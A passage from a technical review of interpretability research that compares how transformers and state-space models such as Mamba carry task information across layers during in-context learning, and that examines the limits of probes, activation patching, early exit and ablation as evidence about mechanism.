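There seem to be no comparable tests of task vectors for three more recent recurrent designs, Mamba-3, RWKV-7 and DeltaNet. Wang and Reid included Mamba-3 in their study and could also read intermediate concepts from its recurrent states. This worked better than reading them from its hidden states on four or five of the six kinds of prompt, depending on the version. In some cases, editing the recurrent state alone redirected Mamba-3's output, but editing the hidden states as well undid the effect.

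The closest work on DeltaNet is *S0 Tuning* (2026), which adapts hybrids of attention and Gated DeltaNet layers by training an initial recurrent state for each task while keeping the weights fixed. A related version that adds a learned offset to the state improved performance by 27.1 percentage points, more than LoRA, a common light fine-tuning method. So the recurrent layers of a hybrid can carry enough information to change how it does a task. But these states were found by gradient descent, and demonstrations might never produce similar ones. Comparing a trained state with the one left by 15 demonstrations of the same task would show how similar they are.

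## How much of the prompt reaches the final token in each architecture?

A state-space layer has to store the demonstrations before the query arrives, whereas in a transformer the query can determine what attention reads from them. Hoang and colleagues derive a limit on what later tokens can read from the recurrent state. They also measure, in 21 models, how well the final token's hidden state indicates the answer's position in the prompt.

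### A limit on what one head can pass on

When a Mamba-2 head reads its state at position t, the weight of an earlier token j is Δⱼ(cₜ·bⱼ)aⱼ₊₁…aₜ, with the coefficients held at the values they took on that prompt. Let m be the last token of the demonstrations. For any j up to m and any t after m, the decay factors split at the boundary, and the weight becomes

Tₜⱼ = lₜ·rⱼ

where lₜ = (aₘ₊₁…aₜ) cₜ and rⱼ = (aⱼ₊₁…aₘ) Δⱼbⱼ

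Both lₜ and rⱼ are lists of N numbers, where N is the number of rows in the recurrent state. The matrix of weights from all earlier tokens to all later ones is therefore the product of a matrix with N columns and a matrix with N rows. Its rank is at most N, so at most N of its rows are independent and the rest are combinations of those.

For example, suppose a prompt has four demonstrations and a state-space head has N = 2, no decay and a step size of 1. The b vectors for the four demonstrations point right, up, left and down. To read the first demonstration, a later token uses a c vector that points right. The table compares the resulting weights with those of an attention head that has the same four directions as keys and a query vector of length 6, which gives scores of 6, 0, −6 and 0.

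| Demonstration | Direction | State-space weight | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 1 | 0.995 |
| 2 | Up | 0 | 0.002 |
| 3 | Left | −1 | 0.000 |
| 4 | Down | 0 | 0.002 |

The state-space head returns the first value minus the third. For four later tokens to each read a different demonstration alone, their weights would have to be (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. As rows, these weights form a matrix of rank 4, so no choice of b and c can produce them when N is 2. Attention avoids this limit because the exponential in the softmax magnifies differences between scores. Hoang and colleagues prove that an attention head needs only two coordinates to separate any number of earlier tokens, as long as its query vectors are long enough.

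The rank limit matters even though a prompt has only one final token, whose single row of weights has rank at most 1. Because the demonstrations come before the query, the vectors rⱼ stay the same when the query changes, so the weights for all possible queries have to share the same N dimensions. A head with N = 128 could not read each of 200 memorised pairs without interference from the others. It might still retrieve the right pair despite some interference, since in the example the right demonstration still gets the largest weight.

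Hoang and colleagues also give a looser limit for a whole layer, which has many heads, on the number of independent ways in which changes to earlier tokens can affect later ones. For a Mamba-2 layer with 80 heads, N = 128, a head width of 64 and a convolution four tokens wide, this limit is 671,488. Each earlier token has a hidden state of 2,560 numbers, so the limit has no effect until more than 262 tokens precede the boundary. Fifteen letter demonstrations take about 60 tokens, too few for either this limit or the single-head limit of 128 to matter. Memory size should therefore not make state-space models handle the letter tasks differently from transformers, but it could affect long lists and documents.

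### Where the answer lies in the prompt

Hoang and colleagues used two retrieval tasks with long prompts. In one, the model must find the value that belongs to a given key among 35 pairs of random identifiers. In the other, it must answer a question using 13 documents, one of which contains the answer. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on the final token's hidden state to predict which of 11 positions held the right pair, or which of seven held the right document. Guessing would be correct 9.1% of the time for pairs and 14.3% for documents. When they shuffled the labels as a check, no probe scored above 9.9% on pairs or 15.1% on documents.

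The models were six transformers, nine state-space or similar recurrent models, and six hybrids. The averages below leave out one transformer, Qwen2.5-32B, because it is much larger than the rest. The "middle" columns give accuracy at the best layer when the answer was in the middle of the prompt.

| Family | Pairs, best layer | Pairs, last layer | Pairs, middle | Documents, best layer | Documents, last layer | Documents, middle |
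|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 94.2% | 78.3% | 88.2% | 68.2% | 40.9% | 51.7% |
| State-space models | 65.0% | 49.5% | 40.7% | 43.1% | 28.9% | 15.2% |
| Hybrids | 99.0% | 92.9% | 98.2% | 60.1% | 40.4% | 43.2% |

Accuracy peaked before the output in all 42 combinations of model and task, and in 35 of them the peak fell between one third and two thirds of the way through the layers. This fits the two-phase account, in which the final token uses the answer's location only until the answer has been retrieved. The size of the decline varied a lot. On pairs, accuracy fell only from 100.0% to 99.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, but from 89.7% to 62.1% in GPT-Neo-1.3B.

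State-space models do worst when the answer is in the middle of the prompt. On documents, their accuracy there is barely above chance, compared with over 90% when the answer is in the last position. Decay can explain why late items are easy to locate, but not why the middle is harder than the beginning. Transformers show a milder form of the same pattern.

The limit on rank does not fully explain the gap either. A head with N = 128 has enough dimensions for 35 separate reads, but each pair takes up dozens of tokens, and storing all of them is harder than pointing to one. The probe might also underestimate what state-space models retrieve. A recurrent state can return the value for a key without recording the pair's position, in which case a position probe would find little even if the model answered correctly.

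Training differs between many of these models, but four of them have about the same size, training text and tokenizer, so they give better evidence for an effect of architecture than the family averages. On pairs, the best layer reached 99.8% in Pythia-2.8B, a transformer, 70.7% in Mamba-2.8B and 79.8% in Mamba2-2.7B. It reached 99.9% in Mamba2Attn-2.7B, a hybrid with attention in only six of its 64 blocks. The family averages also hide some overlap, since RWKV-7, a recurrent model, reached 85.4% and the transformer GPT-Neo-2.7B reached 82.1%.

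In some hybrids, the location becomes readable mainly at stages with attention. In Zamba2, these stages raised accuracy on pairs by an average of 15.3 points, compared with 2.9 for purely recurrent stages. But RecurrentGemma's largest gain, 57.8 points, came at a recurrent layer.

### Why token diversity can fall while TDNV rises

Hoang and colleagues also measured how varied the hidden states of a prompt's tokens are at each layer. They stack the hidden states of all tokens in one prompt into a matrix and compute its singular values, which give the strength of each independent direction. If pₖ is the share of direction k in the total, the effective rank is

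exp(−[p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …])

Effective rank is 2 when two directions are equally strong and near 1 when one direction dominates. On average across seven datasets, transformers kept 87.3% of their peak effective rank at the output, state-space models 55.2% and hybrids 56.1%. DeltaNet was an exception among the recurrent models and kept 93.1%.

Training produces this loss of diversity. When Hoang and colleagues replaced most of the trained weights with random ones, state-space models ended with a much higher effective rank than transformers, so recurrence alone does not make the tokens alike.

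A late loss of diversity in Mamba seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that TDNV rises in its later layers. But effective rank compares different tokens within one prompt, whereas TDNV compares the final tokens of different prompts. Suppose two uppercase prompts have three tokens each, with these invented two-dimensional hidden states:

| Depth | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Effective rank of each prompt | Variance of the two final tokens |
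|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 1.9 | 0 |
| Late | (5, 0), (5, 0), (5, 0) | (0, 5), (0, 5), (0, 5) | 1.0 | 12.5 |

The tokens within each prompt have become identical, while the two prompts have moved apart. The larger variance raises TDNV unless the distance between tasks grows enough to offset it.

The location probes confirm that low diversity among a prompt's hidden states need not remove information from the final token. On pairs, Mamba2-2.7B and Mamba2Attn-2.7B kept only 10.0% and 11.7% of their peak effective rank at the output, but a location probe on the last layer was right 55.1% of the time in Mamba2 and 90.8% in Mamba2Attn. A probe for 11 positions needs at most ten directions of the final token's hidden state, and the values along those directions can differ between prompts even when the hidden states within each prompt are nearly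 alike.

### Recall in one layer or two

Interventions can show how the answer reaches the final token. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models on prompts such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the right continuation is 3. Their prompts had 32 pairs. They replaced the relevant key in the list, here the first C, with a wrong one, which made the correct answer very unlikely. Then they restored the original hidden state at a single token between the first and second layers. The average probability of the correct answer, for models with a hidden width of 256, was as follows:

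| Model | Intact | Wrong key | State restored at the value | State restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

In the transformer, the first layer attaches the key C to the value 3, and the second layer uses this link to find the answer. Based, which alternates short convolutions with a linear form of attention, works the same way. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the information has already reached the query after one layer.

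Mamba can do this because each of its layers applies a short convolution before the recurrent update. When Arora and colleagues intervened inside the layer, they found that the convolution usually carries information about each key to the position of the next key in the list. In the example, information about both C and 3 is available at the position of F, and the layer can write the pair into its recurrent state. Mamba failed to learn the task with a convolution that covered only one token, but succeeded with one that covered two.

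The architecture affects how early a gathering phase could begin. In a transformer, the final token cannot read which label belongs to which input until the second layer. A Mamba layer with a convolution four tokens wide can combine all of "a→A," and store the relation between the letters in the first layer. Mamba could therefore gather simple letter pairs one layer earlier than a transformer. Trained language models may not gather this early, since their TDNV reaches its minimum in the middle layers, which suggests that they use many more layers than they need.

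Arora and colleagues also built a task in which related items could be several tokens apart, as in a sentence with nested phrases. Most architectures kept their usual mechanism, but Mamba without its convolution switched to the two-layer method and still gave the right answer a probability of 93.4%. The number of layers needed for recall therefore depends on the task and the model's components, as well as on whether the model is recurrent.

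### Gather and aggregate heads in large models

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) found the same two steps in pretrained transformers and state-space models. A "gather head" summarizes a stretch of text, such as one answer option, at the last token of that stretch. In a later layer, an "aggregate head" at the prompt's final token selects the relevant summary. This resembles how information gathers at label tokens in classification prompts.

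One study compared Llama-3.1-8B with two state-space models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B, on the multiple-choice test MMLU. It removed each model's later layers and kept only a few heads in the last two layers that remained. It also restricted gather heads to their own answer option and aggregate heads to the resulting summaries. These links were enough for the models to choose the right letter as often as the unmodified ones did.

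The heads are near the middle of each network, in layers 16 and 17 of 32 in Llama and Llamba and layers 35 and 36 of 64 in Falcon-Mamba. Llamba's match with Llama is weak evidence that the architectures converge, because its makers trained it to imitate Llama. Falcon-Mamba is the better test because it was not trained this way.

State-space heads do this less precisely. Their weights spread onto neighbouring tokens, so the models need more heads. The shortened Llama kept 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, while Llamba needed two to keep 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86%.

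The best evidence that aggregation is the weak point comes from a version of Llamba whose layers Bick and colleagues trained separately to imitate Llama's. It scored 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. Restoring Llama's layer 17 raised the score to 50%, while most other replacements had little effect or lowered it. Two attention heads in that layer accounted for the whole gain. Hybrids seem to use attention for the same purpose. In Zamba2-7B, blocking nine attention heads from carrying information from earlier tokens to the final position lowered MMLU accuracy from 64.3% to 34.9%.

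The two-step process seems to contradict the one-layer recall that Arora and colleagues found in Mamba. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to Arora and colleagues' use of shallow models trained on artificial tasks. Item length may also matter. A convolution can join a one-token key to a one-token value, but an answer option often has more tokens than the convolution covers, so an earlier layer has to summarise it first.

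### When the query comes first

Fixed memory does not seem to be the only limit on recall in Mamba-2. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) tested two Mamba-2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with prompts that named a person, listed a phonebook and then asked for that person's number. Because the name came first, the models had to remember only ten digits, but their accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew.

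Adding the word "target" before the right entry improved accuracy substantially. In an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, it more than doubled accuracy on long phonebooks. The model could have identified the entry from the name given at the start, so the extra word only marks the entry as important close to where it appears.

Yarden and colleagues traced the effect to the step size Δ, which controls how strongly each token writes to the recurrent state. When they copied the step sizes for the ten digits from a run with the marker into a run without it, accuracy rose almost to the level of the marked prompt. The reverse swap removed the marker's benefit. Multiplying the original step sizes for those digits by a constant brought accuracy close to 100% or close to zero, depending on the constant. The recurrent state can therefore hold the number until the end of the phonebook if the model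 writes it strongly enough. The method is impractical as a remedy because the researchers had to know which digits mattered.

The models write the relevant entry too weakly because the signal that distinguishes it from the others develops too many layers in. With the marker, a linear probe could identify the right entry after one or two layers. Without it, the signal took nearly ten layers to develop fully in the hidden states and several more to show up in the step sizes. Inserting the step sizes from the marked run helped most in the early-to-middle layers. By the time the model could have identified the right entry, many of the layers that should have stored it had already processed its digits.

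When the query comes last, a state-space model can still use nearby tokens to recognise a label. The arrow in "a→A" may work rather like the word "target", and a convolution would make it available at the label's position from the first layer. This would help explain why Mamba does well on short demonstrations but poorly on a long phonebook. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by changing the separators.

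### How the task changes the layer pattern

The location probes peak near the middle of most models, but other kinds of information can follow a different pattern. The table gives probe scores for the four-layer models that Yuhang Jiang trained to track parity (whether the number of ones in a string so far is even or odd) and the nesting depth of brackets. It also includes a third task, permutation, where the answer is the order of three items after a series of rearrangements. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

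| Task | Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Parity | Mamba | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Permutation | Transformer | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Permutation | Mamba | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Nesting depth | Transformer | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nesting depth | Mamba | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

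The first version of *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models* (2026) described the two architectures as switching roles between parity and nesting depth. The results support a strong effect of the task, since nesting depth becomes readable three layers before parity in the same transformer. The difference between architectures is less clear, because Mamba is never far ahead, the two are nearly level on permutation, and the transformer's score for parity at layer 3 ranged from 0.27 to 0.95 across four training runs.

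The contrast is easier to see in deeper models. When Jiang fine-tuned models to count open brackets in Python code, a probe came within one point of its best accuracy 55% of the way through the layers of Pythia-160M and 83% of the way through those of Mamba-130M.

The first version attributed the reversal to the kind of computation each task requires. Parity and permutation need only an update at each token, whereas tracking brackets was thought to require a stack, a memory of which brackets are open. Jiang later dropped this explanation because nesting depth also needs only an update, plus one for an opening bracket and minus one for a closing one. He had also made predictions for three new tasks before training on them, and none held for both architectures. The current version presents the pattern as an observation with no known cause.

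A model's training objective can matter as much as its input. Jiang trained two groups of models on the same bracket sequences, one to predict the type of the innermost open bracket and the other to predict nesting depth. At layer 3, a probe for the bracket type (chance accuracy 50%) was right 96% of the time in transformers from the first group and 54% in those from the second. For Mamba, the figures were 80% and 50%.

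This difference disappeared in models with 1.4 billion parameters. When Jiang compared Pythia and Mamba at similar task accuracy, a probe recovered the bracket type about equally well from both. An early comparison at that size had seemed to show a gap, but one model had learned the task better than the other. Families of pretrained models also differ in how well they do the task, which could affect comparisons between them, including the location probes.

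## What can layerwise probes establish about mechanism?

Suppose a linear probe on the final arrow's hidden state at layer 14 can distinguish prompts that demonstrate the uppercase task from prompts that demonstrate the next-letter task. This result isn't enough to establish the two-phase account, which also includes a claim about what later layers do with the information. The table lists four claims about such a layer, from weakest to strongest.

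| Claim | Instrument | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The task is decodable at layer 14 | Linear probe or TDNV (early exit for the answer) | The probe names the task correctly on new prompts |
| The model uses the information there | Ablation | Accuracy falls when researchers remove the direction that the probe reads |
| The state is sufficient for the behaviour | Activation patching | The model does the task without demonstrations once it receives the state |
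| A specified circuit computes the task and applies it | Patching single links between matched prompts | Each link carries what the circuit predicts, and together they reproduce the answers |

The order is not quite strict. A hidden state can be sufficient when researchers insert it, even if the model relies on other tokens or layers in an ordinary prompt.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model uses a property that a probe can read from its hidden states. They found the direction the probe uses, removed it from the hidden states, and measured the change in the model's performance. The change can be small even when the probe is accurate. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into many features. Removing features that mattered to both the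 probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

### Readable at most tokens, transferable at few

Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested decodability and sufficiency on the same tokens of the same prompts. They used Gemma 3 models (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and 14 simple tasks, such as antonyms, capitals and choosing one word from a list. Each demonstration had the form "Q: Germany", a line break, and "A: Berlin". The "Q", "A", colons and line breaks are the same in every task, so only the surrounding text can make their hidden states differ between tasks.

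A separate linear probe predicted the task from the hidden state at each layer and each of these tokens. Each probe's data consisted of 100 hidden states per task, for a total of 1,050 training states and 350 held-out test states. The held-out test is essential because a linear classifier with thousands of inputs can usually fit any labels on so few training states. Once the prompt contained one complete example, the probes predicted the task almost perfectly at most of the tokens.

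For the patching test, Li and colleagues followed the task-vector method with a dummy query, using the hidden state of the last colon, just before the answer. They chose the best layer on 50 queries and tested it on the rest. They then repeated the test for the other format tokens, searching for the best layer separately for each token and inserting its hidden state at the matching position.

Transferring states from the last colon made the models do most of the tasks. Transferring states from the other tokens gave near-zero accuracy on most tasks, although probes could read the task from them. Li and colleagues call information that probes can read but that does not transfer "inert", and call the transferable information "just-in-time" because it appears just before the model uses it.

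Even states taken from the last colon did not transfer every task well. On 12 of the 14 tasks, transfer improved as the number of demonstrations grew. The other two required counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three words, and with 32 demonstrations the inserted states recovered less than half of the accuracy that the models reached with the demonstrations in place. The models got better at counting with more demonstrations, so they gathered something from them that one inserted state could not reproduce. Li and colleagues suggest that counting needs intermediate steps that the model does not condense into a single state, or that an inserted state cannot restart. Which tasks transfer badly also depends on the model. In Qwen3 models, they also included English to French and choosing the first of five words.

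The other tokens may not be inert. A state inserted at the "A" can influence the answer only if the colon after "A" attends to it in a later layer, whereas a state inserted at that colon feeds directly into the answer. When Li and colleagues inserted states from the colon after "Q" at the last colon, they partly restored performance on some tasks. A patch can therefore fail because the information was in the wrong place. An ordinary prompt also holds task information at dozens of tokens, while the patch supplies the state of only one.

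They also trained probes on the other format tokens and tested them on the last colon. In the 27-billion-parameter model, these probes were right every time on tasks outside the list-operation group and 74.5% of the time within it, where guessing would give about 6%. The signal the probes detect is therefore encoded in much the same way at tokens that transfer the task and at tokens that don't, so whatever makes a state transferable must be something the probes don't measure.

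In multi-part tasks, the model seems to prepare one part at a time. In one task, the outputs are an opposite, a capital and a French translation, so "upper, Greece, artists" becomes "lower, Athens, artistes". A state from the last colon usually produced only the first output. Li and colleagues then inserted states at the commas between outputs, taking them either from the last colon or from the matching comma of a prompt with eight demonstrations. The table gives the accuracy of the output right after the comma.

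| Model | State from the last colon | State from the matching comma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% |

Accuracy on every later output stayed below 2%. As in Tikhonov and colleagues' car experiment, later parts of the answer need task information from later tokens, so a layerwise curve measured only at the last colon describes only the first part of the answer.

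### Correlates of the task

A probe for task identity may be detecting a feature that only correlates with the task. For example, if naming a country's capital is the only task in the set with cities as answers, the probe can identify that task from a state that encodes only "a city comes next". Adding the task of naming each country's largest city would help, because the two tasks would share their inputs and their type of answer.

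Li and colleagues repeated the test on nine list tasks that draw on the same words, to check whether differences in vocabulary explained the probe's accuracy. Accuracy stayed high, but these tasks still differ in length. Inputs have three or five words, and answers have one, two, three or five. The nine tasks have five combinations of input and answer length, so a probe that used only the lengths would be right 5/9 of the time, or 56%. The real test is telling apart tasks such as reversing three words and shifting three words, which match in both length and vocabulary.

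Researchers can also control for a correlated feature by shuffling labels only among examples that share it. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a state from a written chain of reasoning will help a model solve the task when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position. The control shuffles labels among states from the same position, so position remains equally informative. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes averaged 0.28 higher than the controls in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 higher in Qwen 2.5 7B. An in-context learning study could shuffle task labels among prompts with the same lengths and answer type.

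### When the probe does the work

A probe can also compute a property that the model has not computed. Suppose that a hidden state contains the task (uppercase or next letter) and the query (c or f), but the model has not combined them. A linear probe can give each possible answer one point for the right task and one for the right query:

| Contents of the state | Score for C | Score for F | Score for d | Score for g |
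|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppercase, c | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uppercase, f | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Next letter, c | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Next letter, f | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The correct answer always gets the highest score. A researcher who trained this probe at every layer would therefore conclude that the model represented the answer as soon as it represented the task and the query, and would miss the query phase.

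Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

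| Probe | ELMo layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The neural network predicts parts of speech well, but it memorises random labels nearly as well. The two linear rows matter more for layerwise studies because they show that the choice of measure decides which layer looks better. Layer 1 has higher accuracy but lower selectivity than layer 2. Hewitt and Liang think that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which helps a probe that memorises. A layerwise accuracy curve could peak at the wrong layer for the same reason.

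*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a high score on a control task is not necessarily due to the probe, because the random tags depend only on the word, and a hidden state normally encodes the word's identity.

Controls have prevented at least one false result about in-context tasks. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) trained small neural networks as probes to read answers from the hidden states of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On a task that asks for an object's usual colour, the right answer was among a probe's ten best guesses 82% to 88% of the time. With the answers shuffled between objects, the figure was 88% to 99%. Both figures are high because there are so few common colour words that any ten will usually include the right one.

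Nadaf tested the probes on words they had not seen in training. The control used shuffled answers, which can be predicted for unseen words only from how often each answer occurs. It can therefore show that a probe does better than guessing, but not whether the probe has learned the rule itself. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, a probe for a word's first letter was right 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control. Either the model had computed the first letter, or its state represented the word well enough for the probe to compute it.

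### When the answer becomes readable

Early exit requires no training, so it avoids the problem of an overly capable probe, but it can detect an answer later than the model computes it. If a model computes the answer C at layer 12 but converts it to the output layer's format only at layer 20, early exit detects it at layer 20.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found problems with early exit in several models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, early exit gave no sensible predictions on their example text before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token. Early exit also systematically favours some words. At most layers of GPT-Neo, its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of the 160-million-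 and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by 0.0068 bits.

Their alternative, the tuned lens, translates each layer's hidden state h into the format of the last layer before applying the output layer:

prediction = output layer(Ah + b)

The tuned lens transforms each layer's hidden state using a separate matrix A and vector b for that layer. Belrose and colleagues trained these on ordinary text to match the model's final prediction, not the correct answer, so training doesn't reward the lens for adding facts that are missing from the model. In GPT-Neo, the tuned lens gave sensible predictions at much earlier layers than the logit lens did.

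The tuned lens's matrix A could still add task and query together, as the probe in the table does, which would make the answer appear at too early a layer. The tuned lens therefore gives the earliest plausible layer for the answer, and early exit gives the latest. In Jiang and colleagues' results, early-exit accuracy rises only after the TDNV minimum. Running a tuned lens on the same prompts would show how much of that delay is due to format.

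Differences in scoring can also produce a delay. In Llama-3.1-8B, Nadaf made the model name capitals with 88% accuracy by adding a function vector at layer 4. Yet even with the vector added, the right capital was among early exit's top ten tokens at most 7.8% of the time at any layer. At the last layer, early exit is the model's own next-token prediction, so the gap there can't come from information that early exit fails to read. It probably arises because the accuracy figure counts a capital anywhere in the next five tokens, while early exit checks only the first. Nadaf's larger point, that a vector can steer a model without resembling the answer, doesn't depend on this case.

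Training a separate probe at each layer can hide a change of format. Suppose that at layer 10 all uppercase prompts have the state (1, 0) and all next-letter prompts have the state (−1, 0), and that at layer 20 these become (0, 1) and (0, −1). Separate probes classify every prompt correctly at both layers, and TDNV doesn't change because a rotation preserves distances. But the probe from layer 10 outputs zero for every prompt at layer 20, so it can't distinguish the tasks. The rotation could be the most important step in the network if later layers can apply a task only when it is in the second format.

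Testing each probe on all the other layers would show where the representation changes. Belrose and colleagues ran this test on the tuned lens in Pythia 12B. A lens trained for one layer usually performed only slightly worse on neighbouring layers, and its performance fell further as the statistics of the two layers' hidden states diverged. A sharp drop between two adjacent layers would be stronger evidence of a boundary between phases than a gradual decline.

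### Middle layers do well on other tasks too

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested each layer's hidden states as representations of whole texts on 32 tasks, such as classifying, clustering and ranking documents. These tasks involve no demonstrations. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. This was true of the transformers Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, and of the state-space model Mamba.

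*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews similar findings. In multilingual models, for example, the match between sentences in different languages improves until about three quarters of the way through the layers and then declines.

A peak of task information in the middle of the network is weak evidence for a process specific to in-context learning. The last layers of a language model have to produce scores for the next token, so almost any other information, including an answer's position in a long prompt, is likely to be easier to read from earlier layers. Skean and colleagues attribute the pattern to training a model to predict what comes next. Four vision transformers with other training objectives improved steadily up to the last layer, whereas one that learned to predict the next patch of an image peaked in the middle. Predicting what comes next can't be the whole explanation,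 because BERT, which learns to fill in missing words, also does better before its last layer.

The two architectures were less alike on other measures. In Pythia, the hidden states of a text's tokens became much less varied in the middle layers, while in Mamba this variation changed less across layers. Both architectures do best in the middle layers, but that does not mean they process text in the same way.

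To show that a peak reflects in-context learning, researchers need a comparison that removes the task but keeps the rest of the prompt the same. The best comparison so far comes from Jiang and colleagues, who found that the U-shaped TDNV curve disappears when labels have no relation to inputs.

### How interventions go wrong

Patching can put a model into a state that no prompt would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural states for some class fill a circle of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the circle. The later layers may ignore the difference, or the unnatural state may trigger a computation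 that no natural state triggers but that still produces the expected answer.

A task vector copied from a single prompt avoids this problem because it is a hidden state the model actually produced, unlike an averaged vector or a state with a function vector added to it. But the copied state is still in an unusual context, because the tokens around it come from a prompt with no demonstrations.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models to study how interventions can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could produce the expected answer after an intervention. The distance between an inserted state and natural ones did not reliably show which successful interventions depended on the pathways. Interventions that search for the most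 effective direction to change were especially likely to use them. On a pronoun task, in models with the more visible kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the search's successes relied mostly on those pathways.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen kept the search from using the directions that normally carry the information. Their test can miss pathways whose neurons each stay within the normal range, so the true shares could be higher.

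A different problem with ablation is that other components may make up for the loss. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), an attention head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2 because the rest of the network supplies the other 0.3. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same behaviour for whole attention layers.

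Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that removing a head may lower a model's score by less than the head added, even if no backup switches on. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score and a later neuron subtracts 0.3 in response to the head's output. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.2 rather than 0.5, although no component has changed how it responds to its input. In four models judging whether statements were true, Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of 81 later components responded to the signal roughly in proportion to its strength. Of these, 52 opposed it and 16 reinforced it.

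On either explanation, a small drop in performance after ablation is poor evidence that a component does little. Cho and colleagues cut the links from colons to labels and accuracy fell only slightly, but those links could still carry a good deal of information when they are intact.

The strongest claim, that a model carries out a particular algorithm, is harder still to establish. Researchers usually test it by looking for a mapping between hidden states and the algorithm's variables, which for the two-phase account would be the task and the query. They then swap the value of one variable between two prompts and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm.

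*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that any network can be mapped onto any algorithm that gives the same outputs, if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. The main assumption is that different inputs always produce different hidden states, so a mapping can identify each input and look up the value it needs.

Sutter and colleagues trained flexible mappings on Pythia models that had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The mappings matched a simple algorithm perfectly even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear mappings worked much worse at the third layer than at the first, while flexible ones worked almost perfectly at all three. The layer where a variable seems to exist can therefore depend on the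 mapping. Using only linear mappings avoids the trivial result, but assumes that models store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues note that their proof does not cover whether a mapping learned from limited data would work on new inputs, so testing on new tasks and words is a sensible safeguard.

### Varying the task, the query and the answer

Most of these problems are easier to handle if the task, the query and the answer vary separately. In the letter tasks, where the query is fixed, each answer belongs to one task, so a layer that represents the answer looks like one that represents the task. Days of the week would work better. Take three tasks: give the previous day, the same day or the next day. All three use the same seven words as inputs and outputs, and neither the query nor the answer reveals the task. Each prompt could have four demonstrations that leave out the query's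 own day. (With all six other days, the model could find the answer by elimination.)

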